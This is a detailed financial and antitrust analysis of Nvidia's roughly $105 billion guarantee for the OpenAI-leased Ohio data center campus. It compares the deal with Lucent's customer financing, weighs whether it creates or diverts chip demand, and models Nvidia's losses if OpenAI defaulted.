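In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank made this criticism of the AI industry as a whole, writing that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". This is a narrower claim than saying the demand is false. Outsiders can see total sales but not how much customers would have bought without support from their suppliers.

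A guarantee on a building can support equipment sales worth much more than the building. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that an AI campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt, two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for real estate and power. The ratio in Ohio is similar, according to SB Energy's and Nvidia's estimates.

Lenders' caution about the assets also supports the critics' view. Banks and investors appear to value Nvidia's chips and the surrounding infrastructure less highly than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). If lenders fully accepted Nvidia's argument that other customers could easily take over the Ohio site, SB Energy would need a guarantee less.

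However, the Ohio deal can't have inflated the chip revenue Nvidia has reported so far, because the buildings that would house the chips don't exist yet. For now the criticism applies to Nvidia's projections. It could matter much more for reported revenue if, as Kress expects, labs that need Nvidia's financial backing provide about a quarter of its business next year. Nvidia doesn't separate these sales from the rest in its forecasts.

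### How a failure could spread

If OpenAI, which is both SB Energy's tenant and one of its owners, ran out of money after the first buildings opened, SB Energy would lose most of its data center income and its shares would probably fall. OpenAI would then find it harder to raise cash by selling its SB Energy shares or warrants. SoftBank and Nvidia would lose money on their holdings in both companies. Nvidia would also face claims under the guarantee and lose one of its largest customers.

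The guarantor is weakest just when it has to pay, which bankers call wrong-way risk. This is one reason lenders usually prefer a guarantor whose business has little to do with the borrower's. *NVIDIA, the Circle at Rest*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter (2026), makes a similar point about concentration, arguing that a single credit standing determines the price of four separate instruments.

The shareholdings would pass OpenAI's losses on to its partners, but the guarantee would protect SB Energy's lenders by moving much of their loss to Nvidia, which could bear it far better than SB Energy. Losses would spread much further if Nvidia couldn't pay, or if its difficulties frightened investors away from other AI companies.

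The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of data center developers' debt, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The largest US bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to a wide group that includes technology companies, developers and utilities. These findings show who could be hurt if several projects like the one in Ohio failed at once, but they don't measure the risk from the Ohio project itself, for which SB Energy still has to raise most of the construction money.

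### Why a guarantee is harder to see than a loan

If Nvidia had lent SB Energy $105 billion, Nvidia's cash would have fallen and the loan would have appeared on its balance sheet. Investors could have watched for missed payments and write-downs. The maximum owed under a guarantee appears in the notes to the accounts instead, and a company may record little or no liability if it thinks it will probably never have to pay. For example, Cape Fear Advisors found that Meta has recorded no liability for its residual value guarantee on a campus in Louisiana.

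Lichtenberg reports that the Fed wrote that such arrangements let companies with strong credit support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the stronger companies. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in a speech on 16 November that this can make selloffs worse, because investors don't know where the risk lies. He also said these commitments had grown faster than recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

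A change in how US regulators treat data center debt may make the risk harder to track. Companies that package loans for investors generally have to keep a share of the risk. Hong reports that in July 2026 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, concluded that certain data center debt falls outside this rule.

Critics sometimes exaggerate how much hidden support there is. The Fed counted more than $3 trillion of commitments at seven large companies, including Nvidia, but most of this has nothing to do with guaranteeing customers' debts. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion:

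- $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts
- $1.14 trillion of leases that haven't started
- $115 billion of guarantees and similar support for other companies

Guarantees were therefore about 4% of the total. The Fed's chart ended in June, seven weeks before Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee, and the Fed didn't say whether it had counted that guarantee. Adding it would bring the guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7% of the total, and Ohio would account for almost half of that amount.

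Nvidia disclosed the Ohio guarantee, including its cap, on the day it signed. But the critics are right that the likely cost is hard to estimate, because the terms needed to do so aren't public.

### Lucent and Nortel

The best-known precedent comes from the telecom boom of the late 1990s. After a 1996 US law opened local telephone markets to competition, many new companies borrowed heavily to build networks. Equipment makers competed for these companies' orders by lending them money. The two most often compared with Nvidia are Lucent, formerly AT&T's equipment business, and its Canadian rival Nortel.

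| Company | Support for customers | Annual revenue | Support as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucent, fiscal 2000 | about $8.1 billion of loans and guarantees | about $34 billion | about 24% |
| Nortel, 2000 | about $3.1 billion of customer financing | about $30 billion | about 10% |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2027 | about $118 billion of guarantees | about $420 billion | about 28% |

The figures for Lucent and Nortel include money they had promised but customers had not yet borrowed. Nvidia's revenue is an estimate for the year to January 2027, worked back from its forecast for the following year. On this measure, Nvidia's support is slightly larger than Lucent's was, even without counting Nvidia's promises to rent unsold capacity. But $105 billion of it is for Ohio, where the guarantees won't start to take effect until 2028, when Nvidia expects much higher revenue.

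Lucent's best-known borrower was Winstar, a young company that provided wireless connections to office buildings. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. Lucent refused to advance more money in the spring of 2001, and Winstar soon filed for bankruptcy. Many other new carriers failed around the same time, as investors stopped funding them.

Over fiscal 2001 and 2002, Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts, including customer loans. That equals over 40% of what it had committed in 2000, although the sum also includes ordinary unpaid bills. Nortel's losses on customer loans are harder to separate from its other losses. It had about $1.4 billion of these loans outstanding at the end of 2000, so even if none had been repaid, they would have accounted for only about 5% of its $27 billion loss in 2001. Most of that loss came from acquisitions that had fallen in value.

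The lost sales hurt Lucent more than the bad loans did. Its revenue fell by more than half in two years, even excluding the businesses it had spun off. The customers that couldn't repay their loans had stopped buying equipment, and healthier phone companies also cut their orders.

The Ohio deal most resembles the Lucent case in that OpenAI, like many of Lucent's customers, depends partly on investors' money to expand. If investors stopped providing it, Nvidia could face claims under the guarantee and lose equipment orders at the same time.

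The comparison with Lucent is weaker when it comes to what each supplier financed. Lucent often lent customers the money to buy its equipment, so it could record a sale and never receive the cash. Nvidia's guarantee covers the buildings, and somebody else is supposed to pay for the chips. The deal would look more like Lucent's if Nvidia rented the chips to OpenAI, which the guarantee contract would allow. The guarantee is riskier than Lucent's loans in that it covers property Nvidia doesn't make and can last 20 years.

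Nvidia is also much stronger financially than Lucent was. Lucent's gross margin was roughly 40% in fiscal 2000, and its operations used more cash than they produced. Nvidia's gross margin is above 70%, so its October-quarter revenue of $115.8 billion produced more than $80 billion in gross profit. It also had enough cash to spend $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in nine months. Customer defaults on the scale Lucent suffered would hurt Nvidia, but it has far more profit to absorb the losses.

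Nvidia's customers also differ from the new telecom companies, many of which built networks before they had enough traffic to fill them. Most of the optical fiber laid in those years went unused at first. Nvidia still can't make enough chips to meet its orders, many of which come from large, profitable cloud companies.

However, those companies are less financially comfortable than they were. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will together put more than $800 billion into capital projects in 2026. It would be the first year in which they spent more on such projects than their operations brought in. According to 樊, the Fed noted that strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow "at least" until this year, and that AI investment may soon outpace the telecom boom.

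## Whether the deal creates demand, brings it forward or takes it from rivals

Nvidia hopes to earn $150 billion to $200 billion from each set of equipment in the first part of the Ohio campus. Some of those sales might happen without the guarantee, because another customer might buy the same chips or OpenAI might rent them from a cloud company. The rest would be sales that the guarantee made possible, and they could come about in three ways:

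- New sales: OpenAI buys chips that nobody would otherwise have bought.
- Earlier sales: OpenAI buys chips that it would have bought anyway, but a few years later.
- Sales taken from rivals: OpenAI fills the buildings with Nvidia's equipment when it would otherwise have used AMD's chips or its own.

Critics who say the deal creates artificial demand mostly mean new sales. Each effect would leave different evidence.

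| Effect | What would show it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New sales | Lenders refuse to finance OpenAI's sites without a guarantor, and Nvidia has chips to spare | Nvidia sells every chip it can make |
| Earlier sales | OpenAI's credit improves enough within a few years for it to lease such a site alone | OpenAI's credit never improves, or missing power plants delay the site anyway |
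| Sales taken from rivals | OpenAI cuts or delays its orders for other chips | OpenAI keeps those orders and finds other sites for them |

### Nvidia's shortage of chips

*Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%* (Hsiao, 2026) explained that supply, rather than demand, limits Nvidia's growth forecast for fiscal 2028. *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) put the shortfall at roughly $100 billion, and it doesn't seem to have shrunk since. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter ending in January, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026). That would bring fiscal 2027 revenue to about $424 billion. If customers' plans still imply demand for twice that amount in fiscal 2028, the 75% growth that Nvidia forecast in November would leave about $106 billion of demand unmet.

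During a shortage like this, supporting one customer mainly changes who gets the chips, because another buyer would take any system OpenAI didn't. The largest cloud and internet companies, which need no guarantee, provided 55% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to July. Nvidia said in August that a single lab had been driving the construction boom a year earlier, but that several were now expanding at once. Martin argues that Nvidia is adding to the shortage by using its own finances to turn AI labs' demand into sales. On that view, Nvidia's other customers have to wait longer for chips.

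The shortage is weaker evidence about Ohio than about Nvidia's current sales. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist*. But the Ohio buildings open after that, and nobody knows whether Nvidia will still have more orders than it can fill in 2029 or 2030.

Supply can also grow in response to expected demand. Nvidia raised its commitments for supply and manufacturing capacity from $119 billion to $279 billion between April and July. It bases such orders partly on what it expects customers to need, and OpenAI is one of its largest customers. If the guarantee made Nvidia confident enough to order more memory and chip production for 2029, its suppliers might build factories they otherwise wouldn't have. The extra chips would then bring new sales, even though Nvidia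 had sold out in every earlier year.

### Whether OpenAI needed a guarantor

Nvidia's August quarterly report supports part of the critics' case. Nvidia wrote that AI labs and AI clouds lack investment-grade financing, and that this "could delay customer and partner deployments or reduce the scale" of AI computing. The guarantee could therefore bring sales forward by preventing delays and create new ones by preventing reductions. If labs need Nvidia's help to get buildings, that help very likely affects what they buy.

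SB Energy's companies agreed to the Ohio terms only on condition that Nvidia signed, so this version of the deal did need a guarantor. It doesn't follow that OpenAI had no other way to get the capacity. There were at least four possibilities, none of them easy:

- Paying lenders more. Anthropic's unguaranteed debt cost about 2.75 percentage points more than its guaranteed debt. On the roughly $85 billion that the initial capacity will cost, the same gap would come to about $2.3 billion a year, or 22% on top of the estimated rent.
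- Finding another guarantor. The Ohio contracts already require OpenAI to do this for the rest of the campus if Nvidia declines to back it.
- Leasing through a stronger company, as OpenAI does with Oracle. But S&P cut Oracle's rating partly because of its dependence on OpenAI, so Oracle has less room to take on more.
- Renting Nvidia's chips from cloud companies. OpenAI already does a lot of this. Nvidia estimates that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

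The extra interest on debt without a guarantee looks affordable, but lenders probably wouldn't have provided $85 billion on OpenAI's credit at any reasonable rate. Anthropic raised only about an eighth of its $35 billion without a guarantee. Without Nvidia's guarantee, a smaller campus or a slower build is more realistic than no campus at all.

If OpenAI moves work to Ohio that it would otherwise have done on Nvidia chips in an Oracle or Microsoft data center, Nvidia would have sold the same amount of equipment without giving a guarantee. The deal would still secure the site for Nvidia for 20 years, but the first sale of chips there would neither add to demand nor be taken from a rival.

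### OpenAI's revenue and cash in late 2026

OpenAI's finances have weakened since it signed the lease. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualized revenue projects sales from a short period over a full year, so it isn't the same as what OpenAI has earned. OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

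As recently as October, OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, according to press reports cited in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (袁心玥, 2026). People familiar with the company blame at least part of the gap on the weak reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI also faces stronger competition, particularly for business customers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI.

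OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from operations in its latest reported quarter, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. If that was the third quarter, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. It expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast early in the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. Investors have also become more hesitant. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November, 袁心玥 reports.

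There is also evidence that the business is healthier than those figures suggest:

- Revenue grew by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters, after customers took to GPT-6 in September. Two flat months after a jump like that don't establish a trend.
- OpenAI announced on 2 December that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users.
- Its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, the company told Forlini. (That was before the stall.)
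- Annualized advertising revenue rose from $2 billion to $3 billion, though this is only about 6% of the total.
- OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source who spoke to Forlini. If most of this is cash or easy to sell, it would cover about three years of losses at the rate OpenAI forecasts for 2027.

Three years would take OpenAI to late 2029, when only some of the Ohio buildings should be open. Rent on the whole initial capacity would then add about $10.6 billion a year to its costs, excluding chips.

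OpenAI's total commitments are much larger than any of these sums. *Nvidia, SB Energy Announce Massive Ohio Data Center for OpenAI* (Curry, 2026) puts them at $1.4 trillion for about 30 gigawatts of computing, which equals 28 years of OpenAI's revenue at the current rate. That figure is probably out of date, since it matches one that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in late 2025, and OpenAI has since added the Ohio lease and dropped some projects in Europe. Curry thinks OpenAI may scale back or restructure more of the spending.

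Whether the Ohio sales are new or merely early depends partly on these finances. If growth resumes and OpenAI earns an investment-grade rating around 2029, it could have leased a similar site on its own then, and the deal will have brought Nvidia's sales forward by a few years. If growth doesn't resume, lenders would never have financed the site on OpenAI's credit, so the chips OpenAI installs there will be new sales. But OpenAI might then be unable to afford all the chips, or might default after buying them. The sales that depend most on Nvidia's guarantee are therefore also the most likely to come with a loss.

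### OpenAI's other sources of chips

OpenAI has spent the past year trying to depend less on Nvidia. The capacities below are those the companies announced, and some may have changed since.

| Supplier | Announced | Capacity | What OpenAI gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts | GPUs |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 gigawatts | Chips that OpenAI designs and Broadcom develops with it |
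| Cerebras | January 2026 | 0.75 gigawatts | Very large chips that run finished models quickly |
| Amazon | February 2026 | about 2 gigawatts | Use of Amazon's Trainium chips through its cloud |
| Nvidia | August 2026 | about 12 gigawatts, or 16 with the Ohio option | GPUs and complete systems |

The four rivals' plans total almost 19 gigawatts, compared with Nvidia's 12. These plans aren't equally firm. OpenAI and Broadcom had signed only a term sheet, an outline of a deal, when they announced theirs, and Nvidia's total includes both existing and planned commitments. The companies may also measure gigawatts differently.

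Even so, Nvidia's share of OpenAI's plans is only about 39%. Curry puts Nvidia's share of the whole AI chip market above 85%, without giving a source. He adds that big customers often install their custom chips alongside Nvidia's GPUs rather than in place of them. But OpenAI's plans suggest it is more likely than most customers to move a large part of its work to other chips. An exclusive site is therefore worth more to Nvidia with OpenAI as the tenant than with a customer that has no serious alternatives.

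### What exclusivity removes from the rivals

The exclusivity term closes 4.25 gigawatts to other suppliers, apart from limited exceptions that Nvidia hasn't defined. If OpenAI had divided that capacity in the same proportions as its overall plans, rivals would have supplied about 2.6 gigawatts. That probably overstates their loss, because OpenAI can install their chips elsewhere. The Ohio deal doesn't cancel any of OpenAI's other orders, and AMD's warrants still reward OpenAI for installing AMD's GPUs.

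The deal harms Nvidia's rivals most if sites are scarce, but scarcity is also Nvidia's best argument for the deal as supply planning. Nvidia calls land, power and shell "a critical constraint" and says it aims to secure this capacity exclusively for its own equipment. If sites with power are that scarce, OpenAI will struggle to find room for 19 gigawatts of other chips, and closing a large site to them could delay those orders. If sites are easy to find, the rivals lose little, but Nvidia also gains little by guaranteeing one.

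Nvidia can take a site from rivals only if the site would have existed without Nvidia. If no other company would have guaranteed the Ohio buildings, AMD and Broadcom lost no space there. They could still lose sales through OpenAI's budget, since money that OpenAI spends on rent and Nvidia equipment in Ohio isn't available for their chips elsewhere. With $40 billion of cash going out next year, OpenAI has to choose between suppliers to some extent.

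The restriction will probably matter more in the 2030s than when the buildings open. OpenAI will presumably want to replace the first equipment after several years. By then its own chips might be cheaper or better for much of its work, but it couldn't install them in Ohio while the exclusivity lasted. It would also have less bargaining power over Nvidia's prices there, unless the unpublished agreements limit those prices. OpenAI could keep the old equipment longer or expand at other sites instead, but it would still be paying rent in Ohio.

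### The legal test for exclusive dealing

In exclusive dealing, a buyer agrees to use only one seller's products. US law often allows this because it can give the buyer a reliable supply and the seller enough certainty to invest. Section 3 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits selling or leasing goods on such a condition if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition. The Sherman Act of 1890 covers a wider range of agreements and also prohibits maintaining a monopoly through anticompetitive conduct. The Sherman Act probably fits the Ohio deal better, because the publicly visible promise of exclusivity comes from the landlord in return for a guarantee, not goods.

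The leading case is surprisingly similar to the Ohio deal. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the Supreme Court considered a 20-year contract under which a Florida utility would buy all the coal for a new power station from one supplier. The Court set out roughly these steps:

1. Identify the product.
2. Identify the area in which the buyer could realistically look for other suppliers.
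3. Estimate how much of that market the contract closes to competitors, and consider the seller's strength, the length of the contract and the likely effects on competition.

The Tampa contract covered less than 1% of the relevant coal market, and the Supreme Court upheld it despite its long duration. Later courts have generally worried about exclusive contracts only when they closed about 30% to 40% of a market or more to rivals. In the 2001 Microsoft case, a federal appeals court put the usual figure at roughly 40% to 50%, but added that a monopolist's exclusive contracts could be illegal below that level.

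The Ohio site's share appears to be well below those percentages. If OpenAI installs $150 billion to $200 billion of equipment there over three years, the average is $50 billion to $67 billion a year. Nvidia's data center revenue should be about $690 billion in fiscal 2028 if it remains at 93% of the company's revenue. With Curry's figure of 85% for Nvidia's market share, the AI chip market would be worth about $810 billion a year. The Ohio site would account for about 6% to 8% of that market during those three years, or less if the market kept growing.

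That arithmetic doesn't settle the matter. In the Tampa case, the Supreme Court noted that the seller did not dominate its market, whereas a share above 85% would be strong evidence that Nvidia does. A court might also define a narrower market, such as chips for training the most advanced models, in which the Ohio deal would account for a larger share. And it could consider similar contracts together. In 1949, the Supreme Court ruled against Standard Oil of California's exclusive contracts with petrol stations, which covered only 6.7% of sales in the area, partly because the other large oil companies used the same kind of contract.

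Nvidia doesn't disclose whether its other guarantees and leases include exclusivity. If they do, the relevant figure would be the total for all the sites Nvidia supports. That total could grow quickly if, as Kress expects, a quarter of Nvidia's business comes to depend on its balance sheet.

Nvidia would have reasonable defenses. It could argue that its guarantee added a site to the market, and that no supplier wants to guarantee a building for a competitor's chips. Rivals can also compete for such sites by offering guarantees of their own, as Google and Broadcom have done elsewhere. The 20-year minimum is harder to defend. Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays and can end early if OpenAI's credit improves, so a court might ask why the exclusivity would need to last any longer than the guarantee. (The public text of the contract doesn't show whether it would.)

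### What regulators have asked

Nvidia disclosed in its August report that antitrust authorities in the US, the EU, the UK, South Korea and China had asked about its GPU sales, how it allocates scarce supply, and its investments in and partnerships with companies that develop AI models. Those subjects overlap with the Ohio deal. But Nvidia had been receiving such requests before it signed the deal, and a request for information isn't an accusation. By early December 2026 no regulator had announced an investigation of the Ohio arrangement.

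The only formal finding Nvidia describes is on a different matter. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken the conditions on its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. The regulator objected to Nvidia selling weaker products in China, but Nvidia says US export controls required it to do so.

France's competition authority is asking whether GPUs for gaming and GPUs for data centers are separate product categories. Nvidia discusses this question in connection with export controls, but it could matter more for exclusive dealing, because Nvidia's market share depends on how regulators define these categories.

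### How strong the evidence is for each effect

Of the three effects, taking sales from rivals is the easiest to see in the contract, which stops OpenAI from choosing other chips for these buildings. The loss is probably modest for the chip industry as a whole, but it could be larger for Broadcom and OpenAI's own chip designs, which make up the largest block of OpenAI's non-Nvidia plans. There is no public evidence yet that OpenAI has reduced an order from any of these suppliers because of the Ohio deal.

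The evidence that the deal brings sales forward is indirect but fairly good. OpenAI wants the capacity, has large revenues and has been seeking the credit rating it would need to lease such sites alone, so without the guarantee it could plausibly have bought the chips a few years later. Earlier sales are worth much less to Nvidia than new ones. If Nvidia earned $125 billion of gross profit on the first set of equipment two years sooner because of the deal, it would gain about $18 billion at an 8% discount rate. It would gain the whole $125 billion only if nobody would ever have bought the chips otherwise.

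Of the three possibilities, the idea that the deal creates new sales has the least support at present. As long as Nvidia can't meet its orders, the guarantee mostly moves chips from one customer to another. This could change by the time the Ohio buildings open, if supply has caught up and OpenAI still can't borrow on its own credit. The guarantee would then support purchases that no other customer was waiting to make, as the critics fear.

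## What Nvidia could lose if OpenAI stopped paying

Nvidia earns enough to pay the whole $105 billion, so the guarantee is unlikely to threaten its survival. But an OpenAI failure could cost Nvidia much more than $105 billion if it came during a slump in demand for computing, because Nvidia would also lose chip sales and much of the value of its investments.

### How the cap compares with Nvidia's resources

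| Nvidia's resources (2026) | Amount | Share of the $105 billion cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash and debt securities, end of July | $56.6 billion | 54% |
| Listed shares, end of July | $42.8 billion | 41% |
| Operating cash flow, six months to July | $74.4 billion | 71% |
| Operating income, three months to October | $77.5 billion | 74% |

In July, Nvidia's cash, debt securities and listed shares totaled $99.4 billion, slightly less than the cap. The shares are less dependable than the cash and debt securities. Lock-ups prevented Nvidia from selling most of the shares then. The lock-ups should end before the first Ohio building opens, but many of the shares are in AI companies and would probably lose value if OpenAI failed.

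Nvidia's profits are a better guide to what it can afford. The cap equals about four months of operating income at the October quarter's rate, or about $4.36 per share before tax. Nvidia earned $2.70 per share in that quarter.

But Nvidia spends most of what it earns. In the October quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends and spent about $15.7 billion on other companies' shares. Together these equaled two-thirds of its net income. Cash and debt securities rose from $50.3 billion to $56.6 billion in the July quarter, according to Jon Peddie Research, but Nvidia had sold $25 billion of bonds in June. Without that sale, the total would have fallen by about $19 billion.

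Most of this spending is voluntary. At the October quarter's rate, Nvidia would save $105 billion in about 11 months if it stopped paying dividends and buying back shares. It could also borrow, since its debt was only $33.4 billion in July and it had not used a program that lets it raise up to $25 billion in short-term debt.

### Why the cap overstates the likely loss

Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The Ohio guarantees take effect one building at a time, and each shrinks as OpenAI pays rent.

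The table below estimates how Nvidia's maximum exposure could change. It assumes nine equal phases, with one opening every four months from April 2028. The guaranteed values fall either in a straight line or like the balance of a 20-year mortgage at 7% interest.

| End of year | Straight-line decline | Mortgage-style decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | $34 billion | $35 billion |
| 2030 | $98 billion | $101 billion |
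| 2035 | $72 billion | $85 billion |
| 2040 | $45 billion | $63 billion |
| 2045 | $19 billion | $31 billion |

On these assumptions Nvidia's exposure peaks around the end of 2030 and never quite reaches $105 billion. Construction delays would move the peak later.

Even at the peak, a sale or a new tenant would reduce what Nvidia owed. If OpenAI were insolvent, it might repay Nvidia little of the rest. Nvidia's loss would therefore depend more on what another company would pay for the site than on the cap.

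### Who else could use the site

The largest technology companies could afford the rent of about $10.6 billion a year, which is roughly 1.3% of what Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will probably spend on capital projects in 2026 combined. Each building has its own lease, so they wouldn't have to take the whole site.

Exclusivity would deter some tenants, but the biggest cloud companies buy Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia sold them $60.1 billion of data center products in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Google and Amazon also design their own chips, so they might prefer a building where they could install those.

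Some evidence suggests that large companies will take over data center capacity that others give up. In March 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped about 2 gigawatts of planned data center projects in the US and Europe over six months, and that Google and Meta had taken some of the capacity. Nvidia's promises to rent unsold capacity from AI clouds shrank by $4 billion between July and October, probably because other customers took the space.

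Both examples come from a strong market, and neither involved a tenant's default. No AI campus the size of PORTS-Pike has yet lost its main tenant, so nobody knows what price it would fetch.

If OpenAI failed, other data centers would also need tenants. By Curry's count, OpenAI has plans for up to about 30 gigawatts of computing, seven times the capacity Nvidia is guaranteeing in Ohio. If even a third of that were in use when OpenAI failed, SB Energy would be looking for tenants at the same time as Oracle and OpenAI's other suppliers. Sites near big cities or existing cloud data centers might fill first.

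The tenant most eager to replace OpenAI might be another AI lab, such as Anthropic. Anthropic is growing quickly, but its credit rating was also below investment grade when it raised its chip financing in 2026. SB Energy's lenders might want Nvidia to keep supporting a tenant like that, which the visible contract terms allow. Nvidia could therefore still carry much of the risk after filling the building.

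### Why the losses could come together

Almost all of Nvidia's revenue depends on the same demand that would determine the value of the Ohio site. Blackwood (2026) calculates in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that data centers accounted for about 93% of sales in the October quarter, leaving $8.2 billion from everything else. If that demand fell, Nvidia could have to pay on its guarantee while its own sales were falling, whereas a guarantor in an unrelated business could keep selling its products.

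If OpenAI failed because people wanted less AI computing than the industry had built, Nvidia could face several losses at once:

- SB Energy would get a low price or rent for the Ohio buildings, which would raise the amount Nvidia owed.
- OpenAI would stop buying equipment, and other customers would probably buy less too.
- Nvidia's $30 billion of OpenAI shares could become worthless, and its other AI investments would fall.
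- AI clouds would sell less capacity, so Nvidia would have to rent more of it.
- Nvidia would have ordered more memory and manufacturing capacity than it needed.

Some customers might also be slow to pay for equipment they had already received. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion in July, and five direct customers accounted for 70% of it. These direct customers are often manufacturers or distributors that sell to other companies, so trouble at one large user could affect several of them.

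The supply commitments are the largest of Nvidia's obligations, at $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia published this schedule for the July total:

| Fiscal year | Supply and capacity commitments |
| --- | --- |
| Rest of 2027 (to January 2027) | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion |

About 96% of Nvidia's July commitments fall due by January 2029, when only two or three Ohio buildings are likely to be open. If OpenAI failed in 2027, Nvidia would have a great deal of supply on order but would owe no covered loss in Ohio. By 2030 Nvidia will have paid for most of what it had ordered by July, but it will probably have placed new orders. The growth between July and October suggests that the new orders could be at least as large.

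Nvidia can cancel, postpone or change some supply agreements before it places firm orders, though doing so may cost money. In a shortage, it could also redirect OpenAI's share of the supply to other customers.

### Two scenarios for an OpenAI default

Suppose OpenAI stops paying for all nine buildings at the end of 2030, when their guaranteed value is $100 billion. In both scenarios below, Nvidia also loses the $30 billion it invested in OpenAI.

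In the strong-market scenario, OpenAI has lost its customers to rivals that are still short of computing power. SB Energy recovers 90% of the buildings' guaranteed value within six months, and Nvidia covers the rent until then. OpenAI pays its creditors 20 cents on the dollar. Other customers buy the chips that OpenAI would have bought.

In the weak market, OpenAI fails because demand for computing has fallen everywhere. SB Energy takes a year to recover only 40% of the guaranteed value, and creditors get back 10 cents on the dollar. Nvidia's data center sales fall by 30% from the level implied by its fiscal 2028 forecast. Nvidia's other shareholdings, worth about $86 billion if their value hasn't changed since October, lose half their value. Its supply commitments are still $390 billion, and it has to pay for 10% of them without being able to use the parts.

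| Cost to Nvidia | Strong market | Weak market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortfall on the buildings | $10 billion | $60 billion |
| Rent until SB Energy finds tenants or buyers | $5 billion | $11 billion |
| Repayment from OpenAI | -$3 billion | -$7 billion |
| Net cost of the guarantee | $12 billion | $64 billion |
| OpenAI shares | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Other shares | none | $43 billion |
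| Gross profit lost in one year | none | $150 billion |
| Supplies that Nvidia can't use | none | $39 billion |
| Total | $42 billion | $326 billion |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The result depends especially on the price of the buildings, because each ten-percentage-point change in recovery changes the shortfall by $10 billion. The totals combine payments, falls in the value of shares, and lost profits, so they don't show how much cash Nvidia would need.

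In the strong market, Nvidia would lose more on its OpenAI shares than on the guarantee. In the weak market, the guarantee would account for only about a fifth of Nvidia's total loss, and lost sales would cost more than twice as much as the guarantee. Much of the weak-market loss would therefore happen even if Nvidia had never signed the Ohio deal.

Nvidia could still make the payments on the Ohio buildings in the weak scenario, where data center sales fall 30%. Its operating profit for the year would be roughly $300 billion, assuming a gross margin of 72.5% and $50 billion of operating expenses, and the payments would take about $71 billion of that. Even if the gross margin fell to 50%, total sales would have to drop by about two-thirds before a year's operating profit no longer covered the payments. A drop that large would be extreme but conceivable, since Lucent's sales fell by more than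 half in the telecom bust.

### How many sales would justify the risk

At a 75% gross margin, the $150 billion to $200 billion that Nvidia expects from one generation of equipment would bring a gross profit of about $112 billion to $150 billion. The guarantee deserves credit only for sales that Nvidia would not have made without it. The chance of a default at which the guarantee would just break even is:

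share of sales that depend on the guarantee × gross profit ÷ loss if OpenAI defaults

If 10% of the sales depend on the guarantee, it earns Nvidia about $11 billion to $15 billion, or 11% to 14% of the $105 billion cap. The guarantee would then pay for itself only if the chance of losing the full cap was lower than that percentage. The second loss in the table is the guarantee's net cost in the weak market.

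| Share of sales that depend on the guarantee | Break-even chance of losing $105 billion | Break-even chance of losing $64 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% to 7% | 9% to 12% |
| 10% | 11% to 14% | 18% to 23% |
| 25% | 27% to 36% | 44% to 59% |

OpenAI has no public credit rating to compare with these percentages. Historically, roughly one in ten companies that S&P rated BB have defaulted within ten years, as have between a fifth and a quarter of those rated B. If OpenAI's credit is in that range, a 10% share could justify the risk of a partial loss but would be too small to justify the risk of losing the full cap.

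The share of new sales is very uncertain and could be close to zero during a chip shortage. The estimated $18 billion gain from making the sales two years earlier is similar to the gain from a 14% share of new sales.

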